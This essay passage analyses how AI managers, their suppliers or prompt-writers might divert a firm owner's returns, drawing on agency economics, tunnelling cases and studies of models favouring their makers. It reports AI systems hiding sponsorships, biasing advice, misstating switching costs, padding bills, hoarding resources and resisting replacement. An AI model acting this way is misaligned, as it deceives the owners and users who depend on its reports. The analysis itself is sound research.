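In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit criticises economists for assuming that property rights will stay secure. A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company, and it holds only as long as the state can and will enforce it. Kulveit also compares people dealing with advanced AI to a five-year-old dealing with adults, who know more than the child and can usually change what the child wants. Such influence complicates any test of capture that relies on the owner's wishes. If an AI manager persuaded the freight company's owner that she wanted more lorries than the business needed, she would authorise the spending and it would no longer count as diversion.

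Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, is more confident that people would keep their property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that people could live purely on their investments if AI systems owned property too. He reasons that each generation of AI would expect to become obsolete, and so would not want a rule that let the useless lose their possessions. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that AI systems would extend such protection to humans who produced nothing. Even if Assadi is right, his argument covers open seizure but not diversion, since a manager who respects property in general could still take some of the owners' returns by padding the bills.

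Some writers would therefore give people more than a right to income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank ways of sharing the wealth by how much control they give people. A basic income from the state ranks near the bottom. Personal shareholdings rank higher, though they would rank lower if their owners could not judge what they were voting on. The highest-ranked scheme is admittedly extreme. Each citizen owns equipment with a "kill switch" and can shut it down, much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho also warn against fatalism, since rich countries already make large payments to old and disabled people whose labour the market does not value highly.

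Owners might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and that their feedback loops only make matters worse. Owners who merely suspected their AI managers might sell, sue or demand new laws. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, and they expect countries that restrain AI to fall behind those that do not. Jedlička's criticism makes capture less certain, but resistance can come too late to recover what owners have lost. Parliament intervened in the East India Company in 1773, after Clive and many others had already brought their fortunes home.

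## The case that owners' losses would stay small

The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasts like Christiano's exaggerate how much agents can take. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he starts from the idea that if a firm does twice as much business, its owner will probably lose about twice as much to her managers and still come out ahead.

If the manager who doubles the freight company's distributable profit to $2.4 million also doubles diversion, from $200,000 to $400,000, the owner's dividend still doubles, to $2 million. She would be worse off than under the original manager only if the better one diverted more than $1.4 million, which is well over half the profit instead of a sixth. Hanson knows of no research on agency that predicts such a jump, and he thinks anyone who expects one should have to justify it.

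### Why a cleverer manager need not cost more

Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent could be. Hanson points out that agents' rents in these models are still typically modest.

A textbook example shows why. Suppose the freight company has a human manager with no savings, who can plan routes carefully or carelessly without the owner knowing which. Care takes $50,000 worth of effort and raises the chance of a good year from 50% to 75%. A good year brings in $1 million more than a bad one, so care is worth $250,000 a year on average. The owner can reward care only by paying a bonus after a good year. Care raises the chance of earning that bonus by 25 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $200,000 to make the effort worthwhile. On average the manager then earns $150,000 for $50,000 worth of effort, and the $100,000 difference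 is agency rent. The owner keeps the other $100,000 of the $250,000 that care adds.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a good year with care, *r* is the chance without it and *c* is the cost of care, the rent is

*r* × *c* / (*p* − *r*).

In the formula, the rent depends on how closely results follow effort, not on the manager's intelligence. If a careless manager had only a 25% chance of a good year, the rent would fall to $25,000.

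Hanson lists the conditions that research has found to make agency harder. He does not go through them for AI managers, but most are easy to apply.

| What makes agency harder | With AI managers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can hide information and actions from owners and from other agents | Could rise or fall | The firm's records are complete, but perhaps only another AI system could follow them |
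| Information about results is noisy | Falls | Software can log every delivery and invoice |
| Luck comes between effort and results | Falls a little | The owner could try a manager on many simulated years, though it might behave differently in a test |
| The parties are impatient or risk-averse | Probably falls | Designers may be able to leave these traits out of the manager, but not out of the owner |
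| Agents are unique | Falls with many suppliers, rises with few | The owner can replace a manager only if a comparable one is for sale |
| Agents coordinate easily | Rises | Copies of one model may act alike without communicating |

Hanson also lists owners who can threaten more extreme outcomes. This is puzzling, because a more severe threat usually keeps an agent honest, as the threat of dismissal did in Bengal before 1757. The rest of the list mostly favours the owner, as long as she can choose among several suppliers whose managers do not collude.

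### The twelve-year-old king

Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects the child would do better with more capable helpers.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector deposed him, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitthayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong's third example, the Guangxu Emperor of China, fits less well because he was 27 when the former regent Cixi put him under house arrest. Armstrong argues that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. On this view, economists find modest rents because they study places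 where institutions punish the worst abuses.

Armstrong's examples are child rulers who were deposed, so they can't show how common that outcome was. To show that a gap in ability is dangerous, Armstrong would need evidence that child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did, or lost them more often to able ministers than to dull ones. Louis XIV of France became king at four, left the government to Cardinal Mazarin for years and reigned for 72. Mazarin nevertheless died with an enormous private fortune. Louis avoided the open seizure that Armstrong's examples illustrate, but he seems to have paid a large agency rent.

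Christiano replied that the child king is worse off when a neighboring king hires cleverer advisers, because the child then has to defer more to his own advisers. Hanson asked for a model in which both kings end up worse off, and nobody in the exchange produced one.

### What the models leave out

The owner in the textbook example knows what care costs, what it is worth and how much it improves the odds. She can also refuse to pay a bonus, so on average she cannot lose by offering one. Several of Hanson's critics objected that standard models rule out a disastrous delegation by assuming an owner like this.

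Suppose the owner knows less, and the manager convinces her that care costs $80,000. She will offer a bonus of $320,000, which costs her $240,000 a year on average for care worth $250,000, and the manager's rent will rise from $100,000 to $190,000. The manager could not claim much more than $83,000, because the owner would then do better to accept carelessness. But she can enforce that limit only because she knows that care is worth $250,000. If she relied on the manager for that figure too, she would not know when to refuse. A cleverer manager therefore costs the owner more if she depends on the manager for her information.

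Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research on agency in 2020 and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, one of the economists, explained that the questions in his field usually call for an agent with limited rationality instead. An example is research on how firms profit from their customers' mistakes. That research is not reassuring for owners, because the more capable party exploits the less capable one.

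Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the result, so they expect no general answer to how large AI systems' rents will be. Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Daniel Garrett, another economist they consulted, said it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a harmful action. He suggested that economists pay such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly.

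Hanson considers this a stock complaint that people could make about any theory in any field. He adds that the existing models with a limited principal do not show hugely larger rents. That is some evidence for his side, though not much if there are only two such papers.

As Armstrong pointed out, the models also usually assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would quickly notice if they could not hold AI systems to their agreements, and would stop using them. But the East India Company's directors kept employing servants in Bengal when the council there ignored the covenants against accepting presents, because they had no other way to run the business.

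Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. He said ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and people would lose influence relative to them while growing richer in absolute terms, unless the two sides came into conflict. He compared this to China's rise, which leaves Americans better off unless it leads to conflict. Agency models measure how much an agent gains but not what it does with the gains, so Clive's rent would look the same in them whether he spent it on a country house or on shareholders' votes.

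So even if Hanson is right that rents will be modest, that doesn't rule out capture. But the size of the rents still matters, because Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would get rich through rents. Without rents, the wealth AI systems produce would go to their owners, much as slaveholders kept most of what enslaved people earned above subsistence. A system that people switch off after each task might also be unable to carry a rent over from one year to the next.

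### Whether competition removes the rents

Competition may be the strongest reason to expect small rents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why agents should earn any rent if rivals for the same job can bid it away. Carlier and Davidson had written that agents will get some rents, but revised this to say that AI agents could get some. Carlier still thought some rent very plausible, because eliminating it would take nearly perfect competition, which is rare in practice.

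The freight company's bonus shows how a manager's rent can remain even when rivals bid for the post. A rival might offer to work for a bonus of $150,000 instead of $200,000, but the smaller bonus would not make it worthwhile to be careful, so the owner would get a careless manager. The rival could instead pay $100,000 for the post and accept the full bonus, which would give the owner the whole rent. A human manager with no savings cannot do this, but the company that makes an AI manager could, by paying a deposit or cutting the price of the licence.

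Carlier and Davidson expect competition could be fiercer among AI agents than among people, because copying a trained system is much easier than training another person. They quote the economists Biais and Landier, who argue that complex and opaque tasks produce larger rents. Biais and Landier also think a principal who could auction a job among otherwise identical agents could pick the one with the smallest incentive problem.

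But lower prices compensate the owner only if the seller receives the rent. If an AI manager diverts money to an objective of its own, its maker gains nothing and has no reason to offer a discount. The owner would then have to compare her dividends with those of similar firms and change managers if hers were low. But copies of one model do not compete as separate stewards would. If every freight company used one of the same two or three models, and each model diverted a tenth of the profits, her dividends would look normal and the comparison would not help her.

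### Who would own an automated economy

Some forecasts assume that owners will keep collecting their returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predict extreme inequality among humans on that basis. They think the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated was wrong about the past, because extra capital is of little use without more labor, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, and in developed countries capital's share of income stayed between about 20% and 40%.

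But if machines can do all the work, additional machines will stay useful and capital's share will rise to 100%. People's incomes will then depend on what they own. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, but probably well over 0.9 for American shareholdings. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

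The forecast depends on the returns on capital reaching its owners. Even if capital's share of income is 100% and workers receive nothing, managers could still take some of those returns. Trammell and Patel leave little room for this because they treat AI systems as property. In their account, entrepreneurs become "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", and investors with the same budget get equally good AI advice. They also note that AI agents may be easier than people to commit to a policy, which might keep a family trust to its terms. But a system that can give excellent advice may still not act in the owner's interest, and a commitment helps her only if she can tell what the system has committed to.

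In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion of the essay he criticizes follows from its premises by basic mathematics. He objects to three premises the essay leaves unstated: that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they control their investments despite being intellectually outmatched, and that their property claims are respected indefinitely.

Assadi defends the last of these in *The case for AI property rights*. He points out that the other 49 American states do not seize Alaskans' property, worth roughly $1 trillion, even though they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main explanation is that owners everywhere would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. On AXRP he cited Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, although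 civil war must explain part of the fall. He argues that AI systems with their own wages and property would have the same reason not to seize human owners' property.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, relies more on trade than Assadi's argument, which does not require AI systems to want anything that people sell. They think that under present law humans and AI systems each do best by disempowering the other, even though the conflict would badly hurt both sides. If AI systems had the right to make contracts and hold property, both sides could gain from many small exchanges instead.

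Assadi names three ways his argument could fail. A single AI system might become strong enough to need no one else, AI systems might coordinate so well that they had no use for property, or they might respect only one another's property. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software, which could produce the first outcome, at 5% to 10%. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to stop respecting human property if humans keep a large share of the wealth after losing power, because other groups in that position have often lost their property. Assadi answers that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach but does not rob him. The clearest counterexample he gives to his own argument is Tasmania, where British settlers took everything from people with whom they shared no legal system. He therefore thinks human owners would be safer if AI systems joined the economy gradually.

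This defence relies on AI systems having property to lose, which fits badly with Trammell and Patel's forecast that owners will collect everything because their AI systems own nothing. Assadi told AXRP that people would no longer own AI systems in his scenario, though they could own land, computing companies and almost anything else. AI systems would keep their wages and could invest them. Hanson accepts that AI systems might come to control most capital in this way without any agency failure, and Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it even if human property stays secure. The freight company's owner could not count on both protections, and an AI manager with a lawful bank account would also have somewhere to put the money from padded bills.

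## The case that people behind the AI would take the returns

An AI manager that owned nothing and wanted nothing could still pad the freight company's bills if somebody else collected the money. Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as property, but when a firm licenses its manager, the supplier owns the system and can alter it overnight. The operator, who configures the system and writes its standing instructions, also has some control over it, as does any shareholder with enough votes to choose the operator. On this view, the steward is still a person with ordinary wants, who uses the AI as an instrument.

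This danger would remain even if AI systems did what their designers intend, since the designers might be the ones who profit. Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, therefore treats alignment as a separate question from whether agents serve their users or the corporations that deploy them.

Drago and Laine (2025) make the broadest claim of this kind in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect the returns from AI to go to the few who control it, much as oil revenue often goes to a small ruling circle. AI companies would collect rent from every business and state that replaced its workers, and governments would live on taxes from those companies. Neither the companies nor the governments would need ordinary people's work, so they would have little reason to spend money on ordinary people. The freight company's owner is better placed than most because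 she has capital, but her firm would also pay this rent. The amount would depend on whether the firm could buy its AI manager from another supplier.

### A manager the firm cannot replace

Suppose the freight company pays $200,000 a year for its AI manager. After five years, only the supplier's systems can use everything the manager has learned about customers and hauliers. An equally good rival also charges $200,000, but switching would cost $3 million in botched deliveries and lost business. If the owner can earn 10% a year on her money, avoiding that cost is worth $300,000 a year to her. The supplier can therefore raise its price to almost $500,000 before she has reason to leave.

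In general, if *S* is the cost of switching and *r* is the owner's yearly return on capital, the supplier can charge a yearly premium of up to

*r* × *S*.

If no rival can run the firm at all, the supplier can keep raising the price until the owner would rather close the business.

A supplier that bargains openly for a high price is not diverting the owner's returns, because it owes her no more loyalty than an industrialist owed his landlord. But she would probably ask her AI manager, which is the supplier's product, what switching would cost. If the manager overstated the cost at $6 million, the supplier could charge nearly $800,000, and her own steward would have misled her into paying the extra $300,000.

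Some models favour their makers when they give advice. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models recommended Claude as the AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. The favouritism did not extend to the makers' other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. The questions were also very short, and recommending a maker's assistant is very different from inflating a switching cost.

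*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to business advice. The researchers asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and varied which AI company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Many of the biases in the study were small, and the researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals.

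### Purchases that go to the supplier

A supplier could also profit from what its system buys. The freight company's manager chooses software, computing power and perhaps insurance, all of which the supplier or its affiliates may sell.

Programming agents already make choices of this sort. *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment with Claude Code and Codex, the agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent wrote programs that called a company's AI model, in 25 tasks repeated five times under each of three conditions. When free to choose, Claude Code picked Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time and Codex picked OpenAI's almost always. The researchers then described the rival's software as faster and better documented, using invented figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's software 88% of the time.

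The cause seems to have been the wrapper, meaning the instructions and tools that Anthropic packages around the model. Without it, the same model chose Anthropic in 22% of runs, and in 16% when told that the rival was better. The wrapper described a tool for working with Anthropic's software, which apparently led the model to use that software, although it was never instructed to prefer Anthropic. Anthropic therefore gained from a preference that it may never have intended and that its customers had not asked for.

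Agents also hand work to other AI models. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models from seven companies pass parts of a task to one another, and found that they passed work to models from the same company at 1.5 to 3.7 times the rate expected by chance.

A model may favour one seller without benefiting its own maker. Seven models tested in *The Invisible Hand* (2025) favoured Google's and Amazon's services when writing code, and sometimes changed a user's existing code to use them without being asked. Familiarity from training data could explain that. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers got about 40% of the gains from trade when OpenAI's models bargained, and between 53% and 91% when Alibaba's did. The split was more closely related to which company made the model than to how capable the model was. An owner could lose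 money this way in every negotiation without anyone having planned it, which would be bad management rather than diversion.

### Instructions the owner cannot see

Suppose the freight company's owner hires a consultancy to set up and run her AI manager. The consultancy writes the system prompt, a text the model reads before it starts work, and the owner never sees it. If a fuel supplier pays the consultancy a commission, the consultancy could add one sentence to the prompt telling the model to order the company's fuel from that supplier.

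Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested such a sentence on 23 models acting as travel agents. It suggested that they favour certain airlines, but said they could ignore the suggestion. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off, as company owners often would, and 49% of those who seemed poor.

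In another test, the user had already asked for the cheaper flight. When the models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. None of these models had anything to gain. They were following a hint from an interested party that the user could not see, as a purchasing clerk might.

### Insiders and tunnelling

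Firms often have several owners, and one of them may control the managers. People who control a firm can move its value to themselves through related-party deals, which are deals between the firm and those people or their other businesses. This practice is called tunnelling. Simon Johnson and colleagues, who studied it in *Tunneling* (2000), took the word from the Czech Republic, where people had used it to describe insiders emptying firms as if through an underground passage.

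Suppose the freight company's owner holds 70% of its shares, but a cousin with the other 30% has most of the votes. The firm could distribute $1.2 million, of which the cousin would receive $360,000. Instead, the cousin has the firm pay $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 from a company the cousin owns outright. Distributable profit falls by $400,000. The cousin loses $120,000 in dividends but gains $400,000 through the other company, for a net gain of $280,000, which is the amount the owner loses. A controller who holds a fraction *s* of the shares gains (1 − *s*) dollars for every dollar moved this way, so controllers with smaller stakes gain more per dollar.

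In one well-documented case, Conrad Black controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International through holding companies that had about 30% of its shares but about 73% of the votes. In 2004 a committee of Hollinger's directors reported that Black and his associates had taken more than $400 million between 1997 and 2003, or 95% of the publisher's adjusted net income. Much of it was management fees paid to a private company that Black controlled. Hollinger also sold one publication for $1 to a company that Black and a colleague owned. Black denied wrongdoing. A jury convicted him in 2007 of fraud and obstruction of justice over much smaller sums. An appeals court overturned two of the three fraud convictions, and President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

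AI could make tunnelling harder to find. An outside shareholder might well question a single contract overpriced by $400,000. But an AI manager could spread the same amount over 2,000 small contracts with a dozen affiliates, each overpriced by $200, and write them all for almost nothing. Other owners could use AI to read the contracts, provided the insiders handed them over.

The insider might not have to ask for help. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models on an investment decision at a fictional company. Its chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials, income was on course to fall $30,000 short, and cutting a research or marketing budget would close the gap. Two sentences in the prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Every model also had instructions to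 be objective.

When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, and those that reported to the auditor raised it by 4.3 points. The difference could be chance (one-sided *p* = 0.065). In a follow-up with clearer results, models that reported to the chief executive raised the cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own, and by 4.2 points when it was a colleague's. But three of the eight models in the main experiment did not significantly favour the chief executive's bonus, and several of the eight were old by the time the study appeared. Telling models that the bonus must not affect their advice removed about four fifths of the effect.

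### Competition, open models and the law

Competition among suppliers could compensate owners for being locked in. A supplier that expects to collect an extra $300,000 a year from the freight company can afford to offer up to $3 million in discounts to win its business, because that income is worth $3 million at a 10% return. If suppliers compete hard enough at the start, the owner is compensated in advance. But she has to foresee the later price rises and spend the discount on something other than a larger dividend.

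Competition also gives her a choice of more neutral systems. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model was the least partial, which may show progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising a test. The owner could not have discovered this bias by chatting to her AI manager, because it shows up only over many answers.

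Another reply is that owners can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The maker cannot raise the price of a copy the owner already has, or quietly alter it. But whoever writes the model's instructions can still misuse it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the rate fell to 1%. This defence is easy and effective for someone taking part in the conversation, but it would not protect an absentee owner whose manager buys the fuel without consulting her.

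The law already restricts related-party deals. Depending on the country, firms must disclose them, get independent directors or outside shareholders to approve them, or prove in court that the terms were fair. These rules are well suited to the cousin's contract, though courts vary in how strictly they apply them. Johnson and colleagues describe a French family that had a company it controlled rent a warehouse from another company the family owned. The minority shareholders sued and lost, and the court did not examine whether the rent was fair.

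The rules fit AI suppliers less well. Under IAS 24, the international accounting standard on related parties, a supplier does not become a related party merely because a firm depends on it economically. The standard does cover a company that provides a firm's key management personnel, but it was written with human managers in mind, and a supplier could argue that software is not personnel. Competition law may fill some of the gap. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which Finke and Casper cite, forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services above competitors' similar ones. An AI manager that buys from its maker without showing anyone a ranking might fall outside that wording.

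### Telling human capture from AI capture

If the freight company's owner found $200,000 missing, the best clue to who took it would be where it went. Inflated fees to the cousin's company would suggest that the cousin took it. Spending on computing power that only kept the manager running, and that no person profited from selling, would suggest that the AI system did. Payments to the supplier would be ambiguous, because an AI system might protect its maker to protect itself.

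Finke and Casper face the same ambiguity, because their results fit all three explanations they suggest. A company may have trained its models to play down the company's scandals, the habit may be a by-product of something else, such as training on employees' writing, or a model may have developed it to preserve itself.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate some of the possible causes. Removing Claude Code's wrapper showed that its preference for Anthropic came mostly from the wrapper. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, but that a model given a false identity favored that identity instead. That suggests whoever writes the prompt can redirect a model's loyalty, although word associations are weak evidence about how a model would spend money. An owner could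 also run an open-weight manager on her own machines with instructions she wrote. If it still diverted money, no operator could be to blame, and she would have to suspect its training or an aim of its own.

Financial accounts from many firms would also help. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues looked for tunnelling in Indian business groups. They estimated how much each firm should gain when its industry had a good year, then checked how much of that gain reached its profits. Less than expected reached the firms in which the controlling shareholders had small stakes. Jordan Siegel and Prithwiraj Choudhury later disputed the finding, arguing that differences in business strategy explained the pattern.

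The same method could work on AI-managed firms. Suppose fuel prices fall and most freight companies of a certain size gain $500,000, but those using one supplier's AI manager gain only $400,000. If the profits of the supplier's affiliates rise by the missing amount, the supplier has probably taken it. If nobody's profits rise, the AI managers have either wasted the money or spent it on their own ends. Even clear evidence that the supplier took the money might not settle who benefits in the long run, because Christiano expects influence-seeking AI systems to begin by making money for their owners.

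## Whether a manager with no personal wants would still divert money

The East India Company's employees used their fortunes to buy country estates and seats in Parliament, and left what remained to their children. An AI manager doesn't eat or have children, so it seems to have no reason to take the freight company's money unless a person behind it would benefit.

1. Stewards took money because they wanted to spend it on themselves or their families.
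2. An AI manager has no such wants.
3. Nothing else would give a manager a reason to divert money.

The first premise is mostly true of the Company's servants, though Clive also spent his money on shareholders' votes. It is less true of modern managers. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) sorts managers' failings into low effort, perquisites (comforts and privileges at the firm's expense), excessive growth and self-dealing (also called tunnelling). Self-dealing requires someone to receive the money, but a manager who pursues excessive growth may enjoy the power or respect that comes with a larger firm without receiving any of it.

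The second premise is stronger. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an artificial mind need not care about food, offspring or reputation, and that its only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. A system that learns from human writing may imitate some human wants, but an owner has no reason to ask for them.

The third premise is the weak one. Bostrom grants that people pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status, mates and influence, but he argues that a machine without such concerns would not necessarily stop at a modest level, because resources help with almost any goal. A manager might also pursue a proxy for its intended goal, prefer growth to dividends, or spend money on people and causes it favours.

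In all these cases the owner could lose money to a manager that consumed nothing. But she could also disagree with an honest manager about what was good for her. One way to tell diversion from disagreement is to ask whether the manager would show her its real reasons and figures, and stop if she objected.

### Chasing the wrong measure

Suppose the freight company's AI manager spends $150,000 a year on spare lorries and night drivers. Late deliveries fall from 4% to 1% and customers' ratings rise, but revenue does not. If the manager expects better ratings to bring in business within a few years, and tells the owner so, the two may disagree about whether to wait. If its forecasts show that customers will never pay for the extra punctuality, and it spends the money because its training rewarded high ratings, that is diversion, because the owner never authorised the pursuit of ratings for their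 own sake.

Simple systems can badly misread their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would misread their goals so badly, because language models understand what people mean. As an illustration, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

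A system's statements about what it would do are weaker evidence than its actions. Even if its answer is reliable, it reassures the owner only about gross errors. Mass murder is easy to recognise as wrong, but spending $150,000 on needless punctuality wouldn't trouble anyone's conscience. Thorstad also accepts that some misalignment would be unsurprising, and gives the example of a system that values green tea slightly too much. An error that small could hardly threaten humanity, but it could cost an owner money every year.

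### Keeping resources in reserve

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead a capable system to acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless something counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

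Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals would help with many different final goals. Even a modest final goal might not limit how much a system acquires. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep rechecking the count. Bostrom adds that this assumes the machine gives up nothing it values to get the extra resources. Agents that would have to give up a lot, or that face equally powerful rivals, may have no reason to acquire more.

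Thorstad separates three claims: that resources would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that they will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might show similar restraint.

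This is a good reply to the predictions of catastrophe that Thorstad is targeting. Capture requires much less, since a manager need only keep a modest sum each year. The reply still has some force against capture, because most people who handle an employer's money do not embezzle it, for much the same reasons that Thorstad does not rob banks.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision theory to defend part of the thesis. It represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with random goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Suppose a manager can either keep $300,000, which leaves three outcomes within its reach, or pay the money out, which leads to a fourth. Each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a three in four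 chance of keeping the money.

But nobody would hire a manager with random goals. The freight company's manager was trained to earn profits for its owner, and if the training even roughly worked, the manager probably most prefers an outcome in which she gets paid. Tarsney also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give it unless we know something about its goals. For example, a larger fleet and more computing capacity would give a manager different kinds of power. The thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and no freight manager has that chance.

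Other philosophers are more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore shows that a manager with no personal wants could have a reason to hoard, but not how likely it is to act on that reason.

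If the freight company's manager prepaid $300,000 for three years of computing power, the owner would find it hard to tell whether the manager was diverting money. The manager might be guarding against a price rise, as a careful human manager would. The owner could test this by proposing to hand the contract to a replacement manager. A manager that bought the computing power for the firm should not object, so one that resisted was probably keeping it for its own use.

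### Preferring growth to dividends

Jensen and Meckling (1976) treated perquisites as the main way that managers fail shareholders. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, turned to excessive growth. Free cash flow is the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that would return more than investors could earn elsewhere. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers have reasons to keep it. Growth gives them more resources to control and tends to raise their pay. It also creates senior posts, which firms need if they reward middle managers with promotions. Paying the money out makes the firm more likely to need new capital from investors, who will then examine its plans.

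An AI manager has no use for a salary or a promotion, but it might still keep cash because resources help with its goal, or because outside investors might interfere. Jensen cites Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies, which concluded that their managers maximised "corporate wealth", the purchasing power available to management, instead of the value of the firm. An AI manager could have the same aim without wanting to buy anything for itself.

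Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, leaving the companies with far more cash than good projects to spend it on. Consumption fell and the industry needed to shrink, but the companies kept spending heavily on exploration. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar of this spending produced reserves worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Mobil also bought a retailer, and Exxon a maker of office equipment.

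Jensen blames some of the failed acquisitions on bad luck and on managers' inexperience outside oil. But the exploration spending looked wasteful even at the time, because share prices tended to fall when companies announced more of it. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* credits Jensen with transforming how economists understand payouts to shareholders.

Suppose the freight company's manager keeps $600,000 to buy a warehouse that will earn $36,000 a year, when the owner could earn 10% elsewhere. At that rate the warehouse is worth only $360,000 to her, or 60 cents for each dollar spent. If the manager expected $72,000 a year, it made a mistake. If it expected $36,000 but reported $72,000, it diverted her money. If it reported $36,000 and she approved the purchase, she authorised a bad investment out of her own ignorance.

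### Spending on others

The perquisites that Jensen and Meckling listed in 1976 include charitable gifts, purchases from friends and, as Ma and Shleifer quote them, "a larger than optimal computer to play with". The money for the gifts and purchases goes to someone other than the manager. Ma and Shleifer trace the point to the economist Alfred Marshall, who did not mind if a sole proprietor made unprofitable choices, because the proprietor paid for them. When a manager makes the same choices, the shareholders pay for them.

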